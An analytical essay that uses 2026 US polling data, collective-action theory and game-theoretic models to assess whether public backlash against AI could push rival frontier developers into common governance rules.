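# Can Public Backlash Push AI Developers Toward Coordinated Governance?

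## What does the public dislike about AI, and how much does it care?

A small number of companies, often called frontier developers, compete to build the most capable general artificial intelligence (AI) models, which can write, program and carry out long tasks. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google, Meta and xAI. Because they compete for customers, investors, engineers and computing power, each has a reason not to slow down or spend more on safety unless the others do the same. AI has become unpopular in the United States, where all five are based. Could that unpopularity push them into common rules that none of them would adopt alone?

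Backlash, in what follows, means broad public hostility to AI or its makers, which shows up in polls, votes, protests, boycotts and local opposition to building projects. Coordinated governance means rules on AI development that several rival developers follow together, by agreement or by law. Coordination comes in degrees, and a weak form can look like a strong one from outside, so it helps to have names for five of them:

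1. Solo action: one firm changes its conduct and its rivals carry on as before.
2. Parallel action: several firms make similar moves without agreeing to.
3. Joint promise: several firms publicly undertake to do the same thing. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 is at least this.
4. Checked promise: people outside the firms can inspect whether the firms are keeping their word.
5. Legal duty: a law requires the conduct, and a government can punish a breach.

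AI developers that act alone or in parallel are not practicing coordinated governance, because any of them can reverse course without breaking an agreement. Legal duties are the hardest to escape, but a weak law may require less than a strong voluntary commitment.

### How unpopular AI is

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In a YouGov (2026) poll for *The Economist* on 9–11 May, 71% said so, while 27% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow. The parties were close, with 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans choosing "too fast". The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked 2,140 adults a similar question on 24–28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% thought so, with a wider gap between Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%).

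Two polls by different organisations cannot establish that the partisan gap is growing, but other autumn polls also show a gap. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in a poll of 18–21 September. In a CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), nearly 55% of supporters of President Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, and 27% wanted a pause. AI is still less partisan than most subjects. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a February and March survey in which 1,330 citizens were asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight policy areas better than Trump. AI regulation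 divided the parties least, but the gap was still 65 percentage points.

Whether public hostility to AI is rising depends on the starting year. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) cites YouGov polling in which negative views of AI rose from 34% to just over 50% in three years. The Pew Research Center's longer series shows a flatter trend. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 52% of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, well above the 37% in 2021 but the same as in 2023. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026.

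Young people are the clear exception to this pattern of concern rising early and then holding steady. Among adults under 30, the share who were "more concerned" about AI in Pew's surveys rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, and the share who told Gallup that AI does "more harm than good" rose from 36% to 47% in a single year. In another Gallup survey, which Axios reported in May, only 18% of people aged 14 to 29 felt hopeful about AI.

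How hostile the public appears also depends on whether a poll offers a middle answer. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% expected more good than harm. Gallup let people answer that AI does equal amounts of each, and 52% chose that option, while 39% chose more harm and 9% chose more good. Gallup also asked about society in general rather than daily life, but the middle option probably explains most of the difference. In both polls, critics outnumbered enthusiasts. Many people are ambivalent and keep using AI. Boudreau (2026), in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, reported that AI's favorability had fallen sharply since December while a majority of respondents used it at least once a day.

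British and American opinion is similar on the few questions that allow a comparison. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reviews surveys from both countries. In October 2023, 48% of British respondents thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits and 38% thought the opposite; the American figures that month were 49% and 34%. Global opinion is more favorable. In Stanford University data cited by Axios, the share of respondents worldwide who expect AI to do more good than harm rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. American developers that sell worldwide therefore face a less favorable public at home, where the American laws that could bind them are made.

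### Five grievances, and what rules on frontier models would do about them

People dislike AI for different reasons, and different complaints call for different remedies. Rules on frontier models impose duties on developers when they build and release the most capable systems. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reported that the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily gave two examples at a *Newsweek* webinar: testing a model before release and reporting incidents afterwards. Such duties would address only some of the public's complaints.

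Jobs are the most widely shared worry. In Pew's June survey, 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In Gallup's survey, 79% expected fewer jobs over the next ten years. People are less worried about their own position, but YouGov still found 51% very or somewhat worried that AI would replace jobs that they and their families depend on. Safety testing doesn't address this worry, because a safe and obedient model can still replace a bookkeeper. Pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, might postpone job losses. The other remedies are in labor law and social insurance, where politicians have few proposals ready. Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser who worked with several midterm campaigns, conceded at the *Newsweek* webinar that no robust set of policy answers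 exists yet.

Higher electricity bills are the most common complaint about data centers, the large buildings full of computers where companies train and run their AI models. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) collects this year's polls on the subject. In a national survey of 1,952 registered voters by TrueDot, paid for by OpenAI, 23% named higher bills as their worry about data centers, ahead of harms from AI itself (15%), strain on the grid (15%) and water use (13%). This concern predates the last weeks of the election campaign. In Quinnipiac's March poll of 1,397 adults, 65% opposed an AI data center in their community, with 72% citing electricity costs, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). Utility regulators can change who pays for new power lines and local councils can refuse building permits, but requiring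 companies to test their models would not lower electricity bills.

Worry about children seems to move people strongly, but it is harder to measure because large polls tend to fold it into broader questions. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilize them. They also found that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero for years, through open letters and international summits, until press stories in late August 2025 connected chatbots with suicides. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, and the paper openly argues for mobilizing the public, so its advice on messaging deserves some caution. This is less of a concern for the search data. Rules on how chatbots treat young users would help, and would bind many of the companies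 that build frontier models. But an old and modest model can harm a teenager as easily as a new one can, so rules that cover only frontier models would miss part of the problem.

Distrust of the companies underlies all these complaints. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and Persily traced the feeling partly to years of resentment against social media platforms. Some of the anger is about having no say. In the TrueDot survey, 28% said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, while 23% cited the data centers themselves. A joint promise by the companies would do little to satisfy people who do not believe them. Outside inspection is closer to what they want. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents could pick up to three bodies they would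 most trust to regulate AI, and 48% picked independent experts outside government and industry, 33% a new federal agency and 21% the AI companies. Many people also distrust the government on AI. In a Fox News poll, 63% of registered voters doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly, and 39% of AP-NORC's respondents trusted neither party on the subject.

Loss of control over AI is the complaint that frontier rules fit best. In a Quinnipiac poll taken after public warnings about rogue AI agents, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future systems could threaten human survival. Asked to choose, 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Testing before release can cover both dangers. But in message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues, existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction, was the weakest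 theme in every demographic group. Those tests date from 2025 and opinion may have shifted since, but telling a pollster that something is worrying still takes much less effort than acting on it.

The public's strongest complaints, which concern jobs, electricity bills and children, mostly fall outside what common rules on frontier models would cover. This makes backlash less likely to produce such rules. A company could remove much of the hostility by paying for its own power supply and putting age limits on its chatbot, without changing how it builds its next model, and a legislature could require those steps without regulating how models are built.

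### How much people care

Polls show strong public demand for AI regulation. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found in October that 66% of Americans want more regulation of AI and 12% want less, and that even frequent users favor more by a wide margin. When Quinnipiac offered four views of the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down. And 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". That last figure is weak evidence of what people would give up for safety, because the only downside the question mentions is slower development, which most respondents already wanted.

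An issue's salience is how much it weighs in people's votes and choices, as distinct from what they think about it. Someone can strongly favor AI regulation without considering it when they vote. Drawing on political science research, Trippenbach and colleagues explain that when the public ranks an issue low, elites and institutions largely decide the policy, and a popular majority need not change the outcome. In their June 2025 surveys of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

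The American midterm elections of November 2026 gave pollsters a chance to measure salience directly, and they came back with figures from 1% to 57%. The lowest is from the Republican polling firm Cygnal, whose founder, Brent Buchanan, told the *Newsweek* webinar that AI was "literally the bottom option" among the things that drove people's votes. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues the opposite case from the exit polls. The questions behind the numbers were quite different:

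| What the pollster asked | Poll | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| What drove your vote? | Cygnal, after the election | 1% AI | Mills |
| Most important issue in your vote | TrueDot, October | 3% data centers | Lundry |
| Most important issue facing the country | NBC News, October | 3% AI data centers | Reason |
| Top five issues for the president and Congress | Navigator, October | 21% AI | Navigator Research |
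| How important to your vote? | AP Voter Poll, November | about 25% "crucial" | Lundry |
| How important to your vote for Congress? | NBC News exit poll, November | 56% crucial or major factor | Lundry |
| How much did candidates' positions on data centers influence you? | TrueDot, October | 57% "a lot" or "some" | Lundry |

Polls find less concern about AI and data centers when they ask people to weigh these against other issues than when they ask about them alone. TrueDot ran an experiment that isolates part of this effect. It randomly split its sample and asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, which produced the 57% figure. It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked "how much" only of those who said yes. Of that whole half, 33% reported an influence. Because the split was random, the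 24-point difference comes from the wording, even though OpenAI had an interest in a low number.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, gives two fair reasons to take the issue more seriously than 3% suggests. Nobody would have named data centers as a top issue in 2024, so even 3% is a rise. And voters dislike data centers mainly because of electricity prices, so some of the opposition is counted among the much larger group of voters who named the cost of living. Lundry also links data centers to electricity prices, but concludes that the election was about affordability and that data centers were the part of it voters could see and vote against. Lundry's reading seems better for the question of frontier rules, because if electricity bills drive the opposition, it would fade if power became cheaper.

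AI is quickly becoming a higher priority for the public, however. The share of Americans who put it among their top five priorities for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October, the largest rise of any issue that Navigator Research tested this year. AI is now level with crime and taxes but well behind inflation and the cost of living, which 61% put in their top five. It is too early to know whether the rise will outlast a campaign season in which candidates talked constantly about data centers.

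AI hardly affected how Cygnal's respondents voted, but when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drugmakers. Only the question about voting made them choose among issues, and people who would not change their vote over AI may still welcome limits on the companies.

Broad but shallow public opinion of this kind makes open opposition to regulation unattractive, since so few voters want less regulation, and it lets legislators of either party support a bill without much fear of angering their own side. It is strongest when voters consider the subject separately from issues such as inflation, as they did in the local ballot measures of 3 November, which opponents of data centers won almost everywhere.

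The public's shallow dislike of AI has much less influence over what a law contains. Two-thirds of the public wants "more regulation", but that could mean a strict inspection regime or a weak reporting requirement. A legislator who votes for the weak version runs little risk, because few voters will follow the difference and fewer will change their vote over it. The companies and their investors do follow it. Leading the Future, a political network whose backers include prominent Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in support in August 2025, and its affiliates backed candidates from both parties in the midterms. Developers have also lost few customers to this dislike so far, since many people who think poorly of AI use a chatbot every day.

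## Why is a shared bad reputation hard for rival companies to repair?

Public distrust of AI companies can make it harder for them to win customers, building permits and friendly legislation, so all of them would gain if people thought better of the industry. But this shared benefit doesn't guarantee that any of them will pay to improve the industry's reputation. If OpenAI spent a year making its products safer and the public warmed to AI as a result, Google and Meta would benefit too, without having paid for the work.

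Repairing a shared reputation is a collective-action problem, in which all members of a group would gain if everyone contributed, but each gains more by leaving the work to others. A member who benefits without contributing is a free rider.

### Why each firm waits for the others

Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that a group with a common interest won't necessarily act on it, even if every member is rational and they all agree on what they want. Scholars had long assumed that groups would, much as a person acts on a private interest. The problem arises with collective goods, which are benefits that nobody can withhold from members who didn't contribute.

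In a hypothetical industry of five equal-sized AI developers, each can adopt a safeguard, such as a long round of outside testing before release, at a cost of 4. Each adoption makes the public less hostile and saves the industry 10 in losses from backlash. The five firms share that saving equally, so each gets 2, regardless of which firm paid for the safeguard.

| Firms that adopt | Net gain of each adopter | Gain of each firm that holds out |
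|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 6 | – |

If all five firms adopt, each gains 6. A firm that is the only one to adopt loses 2, and a firm that holds out while the other four adopt gains 8. Whatever its rivals do, a firm is better off by 2 if it doesn't adopt. So no firm adopts, and together the five miss out on 30.

Olson gave a general test for when a member of a group will pay for a collective good alone. The member will pay if its fraction of the group's gain, F, is greater than C/V, where C is the cost of the good and V is the gain to the whole group. In the example, C/V is 4/10, or 0.4, and each firm's fraction is only 0.2, so no firm meets the test.

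Small groups do better because each member receives a larger share of the benefit. If the industry had two equal firms instead of five, each would receive half of the 10, and a firm that adopted alone would gain 1. With three firms, each would receive about 3.3, and a firm that adopted alone would lose.

Groups with one dominant member also do better. If one of the five developers bears half of all the losses from backlash, it saves 5 by adopting safeguards, pays 4 and comes out 1 ahead. Its four rivals share the other 5 and pay nothing, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The industry still does poorly, because the smaller firms have no reason to add safeguards of their own, and one adoption saves 10 where five would have saved 50. A developer in this example must bear at least 40% of the industry's losses to recover its costs, and it isn't obvious that any frontier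 developer does.

Five equal firms could still repair a shared reputation, though. Olson was most pessimistic about large groups, where nobody notices whether one more member contributes. When no member would provide the collective good alone but everyone can see who contributes, he thought the group might or might not get the good, and would certainly need some coordination to do so. In *collective action*, an entry in a dictionary of economics, Olson (2008) adds that firms in a small group have a reason to bargain because each one's conduct visibly affects the others' profits.

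The table shows how such a bargain could hold. Suppose three of the five developers agree to adopt, each on condition that the other two do, and each gains 2. If one leaves, the remaining two only break even, and either would do better to drop out as well. The firm that left would then gain nothing, so it stays as long as it expects this. Each of the three would rather be one of the two outsiders, who gain 6 without adopting, so they may argue for a long time about who has to join. The arrangement also depends on each firm being able to see what the others are doing.

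The same logic makes it much easier for a handful of companies to organize against a rule than for an angry public to organize for it. Millions of people may want stricter rules on AI, but each has a tiny share in the result and almost no influence over it, so few will spend much time or money on getting them. Olson pointed out that most consumers in every major country belong to no organization that works mainly for them. Large groups that do organize usually rely on what he called selective incentives, rewards or punishments that depend on whether a member has contributed. A labor union can make membership a condition of employment, but nobody can impose a similar requirement on people who are unhappy with AI.

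### How some groups have managed it

Many scholars drew a harsher conclusion from this theory than Olson did. They held that people who share a commons, a resource such as a pasture or fishery that any of them can overuse, will ruin it unless a government takes control of it or divides it into private property. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) objected that this view treats people like prisoners who can't change the rules they live under. She collected cases of farmers, herders and fishers who had written their own rules, some of which had lasted for generations.

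She also showed that outside control can make things worse. In her example, two herders each earn 10 if both limit their grazing and nothing if both overgraze. A herder who overgrazes while the other holds back earns 11, so each is tempted to do it. An agency that fines every overgrazer 2, and nobody else, solves the problem. But if the agency fines only 70% of overgrazers, along with 30% of herders who obey, both herders go back to overgrazing and end up poorer than they would be without an agency. With these payoffs, the agency has to be right more than 75% of the time to prevent overgrazing. A regulator that can't tell careful AI developers from careless ones could have the same problem.

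According to the summary in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008), members of a self-governing group must be able to negotiate common rules, observe whether others follow them, and enforce them. The long-lived groups in Ostrom's book had settled who belonged, and members usually had a say in changing the rules. Penalties started small and could rise to banishment. Monitoring often took little effort. Where farmers take turns with irrigation water, the next in line waits at the channel and sees at once if the farmer before them runs over time.

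Ostrom argued that concern for reputation and a shared norm of keeping promises were not enough alone. If they had been, these communities would not have spent money on guards. Most people in her cases were willing to follow the rules if others did too, and enforcement reassured them that others weren't taking advantage of them. In *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms*, Ostrom (2000) called such people "conditional cooperators" and assumed that they live alongside purely selfish people and others willing to punish cheats.

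Companies have occasionally met these conditions. Yue and Ingram, in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, describe the New York Clearing House Association, a club of commercial banks. During a panic, trouble at one bank could destroy confidence in the rest, so every bank had a reason to want its rivals to be prudent. Yue and Ingram explain that the association limited the damage because the banks had worked together before and could use their transactions to measure what each contributed and used. The association could also inspect, punish and expel members. The bankers formed a close community, which made cheating easier to notice and more harmful to the cheater.

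AI developers are few enough to negotiate, but monitoring and punishing one another is harder. A developer can train a model for months while its rivals have little idea how carefully it is testing for dangers. American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, often forbids an industry body from punishing its members, as Barnett and King note. Expulsion also only hurts a firm that depends on the other members. Banks did, because they had to settle payments with one another every day, but Meta can release a model without any help from Anthropic.

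### How a reputation becomes a commons

Several firms can share one reputation. In *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996), the economist Jean Tirole argued that outsiders judge a member partly by the group's past because they see the member's own record only imperfectly. Collective reputations matter when outsiders can see some individual conduct but not all of it. If they saw everything, they would have no use for the group's reputation, and if they saw nothing, no member would have a reason to behave well.

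Tirole's model also explains why a bad reputation is so hard to repair. In the version first circulated as a working paper (Tirole, 1993), people decide whether to trust a trading partner after a glimpse of that person's record. If cheating becomes unusually profitable for a single period and everyone who can be tempted cheats, their damaged records leave them with less to lose, so they keep cheating. Newcomers arrive with clean records, but partners can't tell them from past cheaters who were never caught, so they distrust both. If the suspicion lasts long enough, newcomers no longer benefit from being honest and start cheating as well. A brief episode of cheating can therefore destroy trust permanently, while a brief period of good behavior doesn't restore it. Tirole called this asymmetry an example, not a general law.

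The groups in his model are the employees of a firm or the members of a society. In 2002 the management scholars Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett extended the idea to industries, calling it a reputation commons. Barnett and King explain that a commons exists only when observers can't judge each firm independently of its rivals. One firm's conduct then changes what people think of the others, so they all share a reputation that any of them can damage. An industry is less able than a firm to protect its reputation, because manufacturers can't dismiss a rival that builds bad cars the way a manufacturer can dismiss a worker who does.

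Share prices suggest that one firm's accident or misconduct can harm other firms. Barnett and King cite a 1985 study by Jarrell and Peltzman, which found that when one drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 rivals fell by 1% on average. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall. If buyers had simply switched to a sound brand, General Motors should have gained. Barnett and King's own research found similar harm to other firms after accidents in the chemical industry. These findings all reflect the fears of investors, who may have expected new regulation or higher costs as much as a loss of public trust.

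Outsiders can also make firms suffer for one another's conduct by punishing them without distinguishing among them. The United States government could not work out which chemical companies had contributed to old toxic waste dumps, so it charged every producer a cleanup fee. Activists have sometimes chosen targets almost arbitrarily. Protesters against bad working conditions in the coffee and shoe trades targeted Starbucks and Nike, whose suppliers were no worse than their rivals' and in some cases better.

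How badly free riding hurts an industry depends on how each firm's conduct affects the shared reputation. In the five-firm example, every safeguard helps by the same amount. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, based on a case study of European chlorine companies, argues that an industry's reputation is increasingly a "weak link" good, which is only as strong as its worst contributor. Suppose, then, that the five developers save 10 each if all of them adopt the safeguard and nothing if even one does not. A firm that holds out while the others adopt now gets nothing, instead of the 6 it would gain by joining them. But a firm that adopts while a rival doesn't loses the 4 it spent, so no firm wants to adopt until it is sure all the others will. If one disaster at one company could turn the public against all AI, the weak-link version is the more realistic one, and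 a promise by only four of the five developers would be worth little.

*The Incentive Properties of Collective Reputation* presents a model in which outsiders only sometimes recognize good work. In this model, producers who share a reputation can do better work than producers who are judged separately, but their groups break up unless members can pay one another. Competing AI companies would find such payments awkward to arrange.

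A cheaper option for a firm is to improve the industry's image without improving its conduct. Critics of self-regulation quoted by Yue and Ingram suspect that this often happens, and a simple calculation shows why it might. Suppose that an advertising campaign costs 1 and saves the industry 6, much less than a safeguard does. Each of the five firms gets 1.2 from the campaign, so any one of them would gain by paying for all of it. No firm would pay for the safeguard alone, even though it produces a larger net benefit for the industry.

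### When it pays to stand out

So far each safeguard has benefited every firm equally. In practice the firm that paid may keep a larger share of the benefit, because customers and regulators may notice who was careful. Let *s* be the share that goes to rivals. A firm that adopts the safeguard keeps 10(1 − *s*) and pays 4, so it gains by acting alone only if 10(1 − *s*) > 4, or *s* is below 0.6. In the original example *s* is 0.8, since four of the five equal shares go to other firms. A more expensive safeguard requires a smaller *s*. If it cost 8, *s* would have to be below 0.2.

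Olson's theory helps to explain what *s* depends on. Firms are opponents when they compete for sales, because a customer won by one is lost to the others. They are on the same side when they ask for a tax cut, because what one receives takes nothing from the rest. A good reputation for AI in general benefits every firm, as a tax cut does, but a firm that gains a better reputation than its rivals does so at their expense, as it does when it gains market share.

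If the public can tell firms apart, a developer can profit from being safer than its competitors, which gives them a reason to catch up. This is often called a "race to the top", and it requires no agreement or trust between rivals. But if the public judges all firms alike, a careful firm pays the full cost of its precautions while most of the benefit goes to its rivals, so the spending is worthwhile only if firms act together.

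A company struggles to stand out when outsiders can't check its claims about itself. A seal of approval can help, but Barnett and King list some demanding conditions. The seal must be too expensive for poor performers to obtain but worthwhile for good ones, and somebody credible, usually an outside auditor, has to check. Customers or others must also be able to reward the firms that earn it. An independent inspector of AI models would therefore not only catch offenders but also show which developers were careful, which would lower *s* and give each developer a selfish reason to take care.

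Activists sometimes prefer to target companies known for being responsible, Yue and Ingram report, because they expect these companies to give in more easily. Rivals may also distrust a company that takes the lead. After a 1995 scandal over a sweatshop in El Monte, some Californian clothing firms tried to form an alliance against sweatshops with their main competitors, but the competitors suspected a trick to gain an advantage, and the alliance never formed. An AI company that proposes common safety rules can expect the same suspicion, especially if it already meets those rules.

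### A model of media pressure on AI companies

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) uses evolutionary game theory to study whether safe development would be profitable without any law if the press helped people judge each AI company separately. In this kind of model, players don't plan ahead. They tend to copy whatever has been earning more than average, so successful strategies spread.

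The players are creators, who make either safe or unsafe products, and users, who decide whether to adopt them. A creator gains 0.4 each time a user adopts its product, but a safe product costs extra to make. A user gains 0.4 from adopting a safe product and loses 0.8 from adopting an unsafe one. Some users adopt everything and some adopt nothing. Others pay to follow a careful news outlet, which investigates creators and judges them correctly 90% of the time. The rest follow a free outlet that doesn't investigate and is no more accurate than a coin toss.

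If every user follows the careful outlet, users adopt a safe product 90% of the time, which earns its creator 0.36 before the cost of safety, and an unsafe product 10% of the time, which earns 0.04. Safety is therefore worth it to the creator if it costs less than 0.32. If the outlet were right only 70% of the time, that limit would fall to 0.16, and at 50% creators would have no reason to be safe. In the simulations, where audiences were mixed, as real ones are, cooperation between creators and users broke down once safety cost more than about 0.25 or following the careful outlet cost users more than about 0.35. The higher either cost was, the more accurate the reporting had to be to sustain cooperation.

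Even when these conditions held, safety did not last. As users began to follow the careful outlet, safe creators prospered and took over. Paying for news then seemed wasteful, so users adopted everything without checking. Unsafe creators spread by exploiting them, which made careful news valuable again, and the cycle repeated.

The outcome also depended on the starting mixture. In one setting, the cycle appeared if half of the creators were safe at the start, but if only 45% were, the system collapsed until every creator was unsafe and no user adopted anything. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than 1.17 million starting mixtures, and 38.6% ended in this collapse. In a second version, with 100 users and 50 creators who occasionally tried a new strategy at random, the population could recover from the collapse.

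This offers some support for the idea that publicity can discipline AI companies, but it rests on two generous assumptions. The model assumes that the press judges creators one by one, so an unsafe creator doesn't damage a safe one's reputation. It also assumes that an unsafe product harms only its users, who can protect themselves by refusing it. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out wider harms to society. A person who loses a job to AI, or pays more for electricity because of a data center, gains nothing by giving up a chatbot. Many Americans who think badly of AI still use it every day, which weakens the only punishment in the model, refusing the product.

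### Can people tell AI developers apart?

There are good reasons to think the public can tell AI companies apart. There are few frontier developers, and several are well known. Journalists usually know whose product did something wrong, and the company sometimes responds. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues mention that Google improved its AI search answers after one of them recommended glue as a pizza ingredient, and that Apple apologized and changed its practice after the *Guardian* revealed that contractors were listening to private recordings made by its voice assistant, Siri. In both cases the press blamed one company for something specific it had done. Business customers are probably even better at telling the companies apart, because they can test several products before buying.

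Much of what people dislike about AI can't be traced to one company. A bookkeeper who loses a job to AI can seldom say which company's model was responsible, and would be no better off if the employer had bought a different one. From outside, a developer that takes precautions against a loss of control also looks much like one that doesn't, until something goes wrong. Polls about "AI companies" can't show whether people distinguish between developers, since they don't let respondents rate one company above another.

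The value of *s* probably differs from one complaint to another. It should be fairly low when a named chatbot harms a child, because parents, reporters and lawyers all know whom to blame, and the company can win back some trust by fixing its product. Data centers are somewhere in between, because neighbors often know who is building one, but the effect on electricity prices comes from all data centers together. For job losses and the danger of losing control of AI, *s* is probably close to 1. Public anger should therefore be good at getting individual companies to correct visible faults, but much worse at getting them to take costly precautions that the public can't see.

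Even voters who know which company they trust may be unable to reward it through politics, because legislators usually write rules for a whole category of firms. A careful developer can then face the same restrictions as a careless one.

Pacing is the hardest case. A developer that slows down alone loses business to faster rivals, on top of the direct cost of waiting. Suppose the direct cost is 4 and the lost business is worth another 8. The total of 12 is more than the 10 that its slowdown saves the industry, so the firm would lose by slowing down even if it kept the entire benefit. If all five firms slowed down together, none would lose business to the others, and each would again bear a cost of only 4 and come out 6 ahead.

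## How does public anger give rivals a reason to accept common rules?

Rival AI developers could all gain from testing more or slowing down, yet each could still wait for the others to start. Public anger can change this if it makes waiting expensive. It can hurt a company financially in seven main ways, some of which affect one company and others the whole industry.

| Channel | How anger becomes a cost | Who bears it |
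|---|---|---|
| Customers | People cancel subscriptions and businesses choose another supplier | Mostly the firm they blame |
| Employees and recruits | Staff resign or protest, and candidates turn down offers | Mostly one firm, unless people avoid the whole field |
| Investors and stock listings | Shareholders sell, or buyers of newly listed shares pay less | One firm after a scandal, all of them when investors expect a new law |
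| Insurers | Insurers raise premiums, demand precautions or refuse to cover AI harms | One firm if insurers can judge its risks, otherwise all |
| Courts | Juries award damages and judges order changes | The firm that lost, though rivals may face similar claims |
| Local permits | Councils delay or refuse data centers | The firm that wants to build, or all firms if a council bans them |
| Votes and laws | Legislators impose duties and penalties | Usually every firm in the category |

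Public anger that hurts one company gives that company a reason to fix its own conduct. Its rivals may do nothing or even profit, since a customer who quits ChatGPT in disgust may well subscribe to Claude. When anger hurts the whole industry, every company has a reason to calm the public, but each can still leave the work to the others. Legislators can get around this problem by making their decision depend on what the whole industry does, which is hard for an individual customer to do.

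Employees probably have influence out of proportion to their numbers, because skilled AI researchers are scarce and rivals are eager to hire them. A developer that loses researchers over its safety record may copy the policies of the firm they joined, but the two firms would still be acting in parallel, without an agreement.

Lawsuits work best under specific conditions. Volden and Wiseman (2012), in *Governmental Regulation and Self-Regulation*, modeled a firm that sells a product whose quality outsiders can't easily see, under a government that sets a standard but can't enforce it. In their model, the prospect of a lawsuit makes the firm take care if the penalty is large, the firm values its future business, and poor quality is likely to end in disaster. A chatbot that harms an identifiable child could meet these conditions. Job losses probably couldn't, because a worker replaced by a well-made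 product has no obvious claim against its maker. The same is probably true of a catastrophe so large that no company could pay for it.

In their model, an official standard can also make a firm willing to spend more on quality, even without enforcement. Customers pay extra for a product they believe to be good, and Volden and Wiseman assume that this premium doubles if the government has set a high standard. But if outsiders can't observe quality at all, and no lawsuit or activist exposes it, the firm makes the poor version whatever the government recommends.

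Local opposition can make one company's accident costly for another. When the Long Island Lighting Company planned a nuclear power plant at Shoreham, New York, the public supported it at first. Protesters began to win people over after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a Pennsylvania plant owned by other companies, and rising costs eventually forced the Long Island company to abandon the project. The protesters deserve only part of the credit, because they needed the accident to make their case.

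### What protests and boycotts do to their targets

Most boycotts don't cost their targets many sales. In the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?* (2017), the management professor Brayden King gives two reasons. People tend to keep buying what they usually buy, even from companies they denounce. Many boycotters were also never customers, so animal rights activists who boycott KFC, for example, take little business from it.

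There are exceptions. Soule (2021), in *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?*, notes that sales fell by 4.7% after the campaigns against sweatshops in the 1990s, and that the clothing company Fruit of the Loom lost $50 million in sales during a 2009 boycott over a factory closure in Honduras. Soule was arguing that protest works, so these are probably among the most successful campaigns.

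Investors react more than customers do. Sarah Soule and Brayden King studied 342 protests against publicly traded companies that the *New York Times* reported between 1962 and 1990. They estimated each company's expected returns from how its shares usually moved with the market. From 20 days before a protest to 5 days after it, the shares did 1.03% worse than expected on average. When Soule and King left out protests that coincided with other company news, such as earnings reports or layoffs, the shortfall shrank to 0.40%, which was still statistically significant. More than half of the original drop may therefore have had little to do with the protests.

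The subject of a protest mattered more than its size. With other factors held constant, returns were about 4 percentage points lower when the protest concerned labor and about 5.6 points lower when it concerned consumers. Protests about the environment or morality had no detectable effect, and neither did crowd size, the number of organizations involved or a call for a boycott. Each additional paragraph in the *New York Times* was associated with a further drop of 0.1 points. Companies that the newspaper had already covered heavily suffered less, perhaps because investors learned little new from the protest.

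These results aren't very encouraging for people who want to slow AI down by protesting. The leading developers are already famous, and protests about extinction resemble the moral and environmental protests that investors didn't react to. The labor protests in the study were mostly about how companies treated their own workers, such as a 1986 march by Minnesota students in support of strikers at the food company Hormel. Investors might even take protests against AI replacing workers as evidence that the product works.

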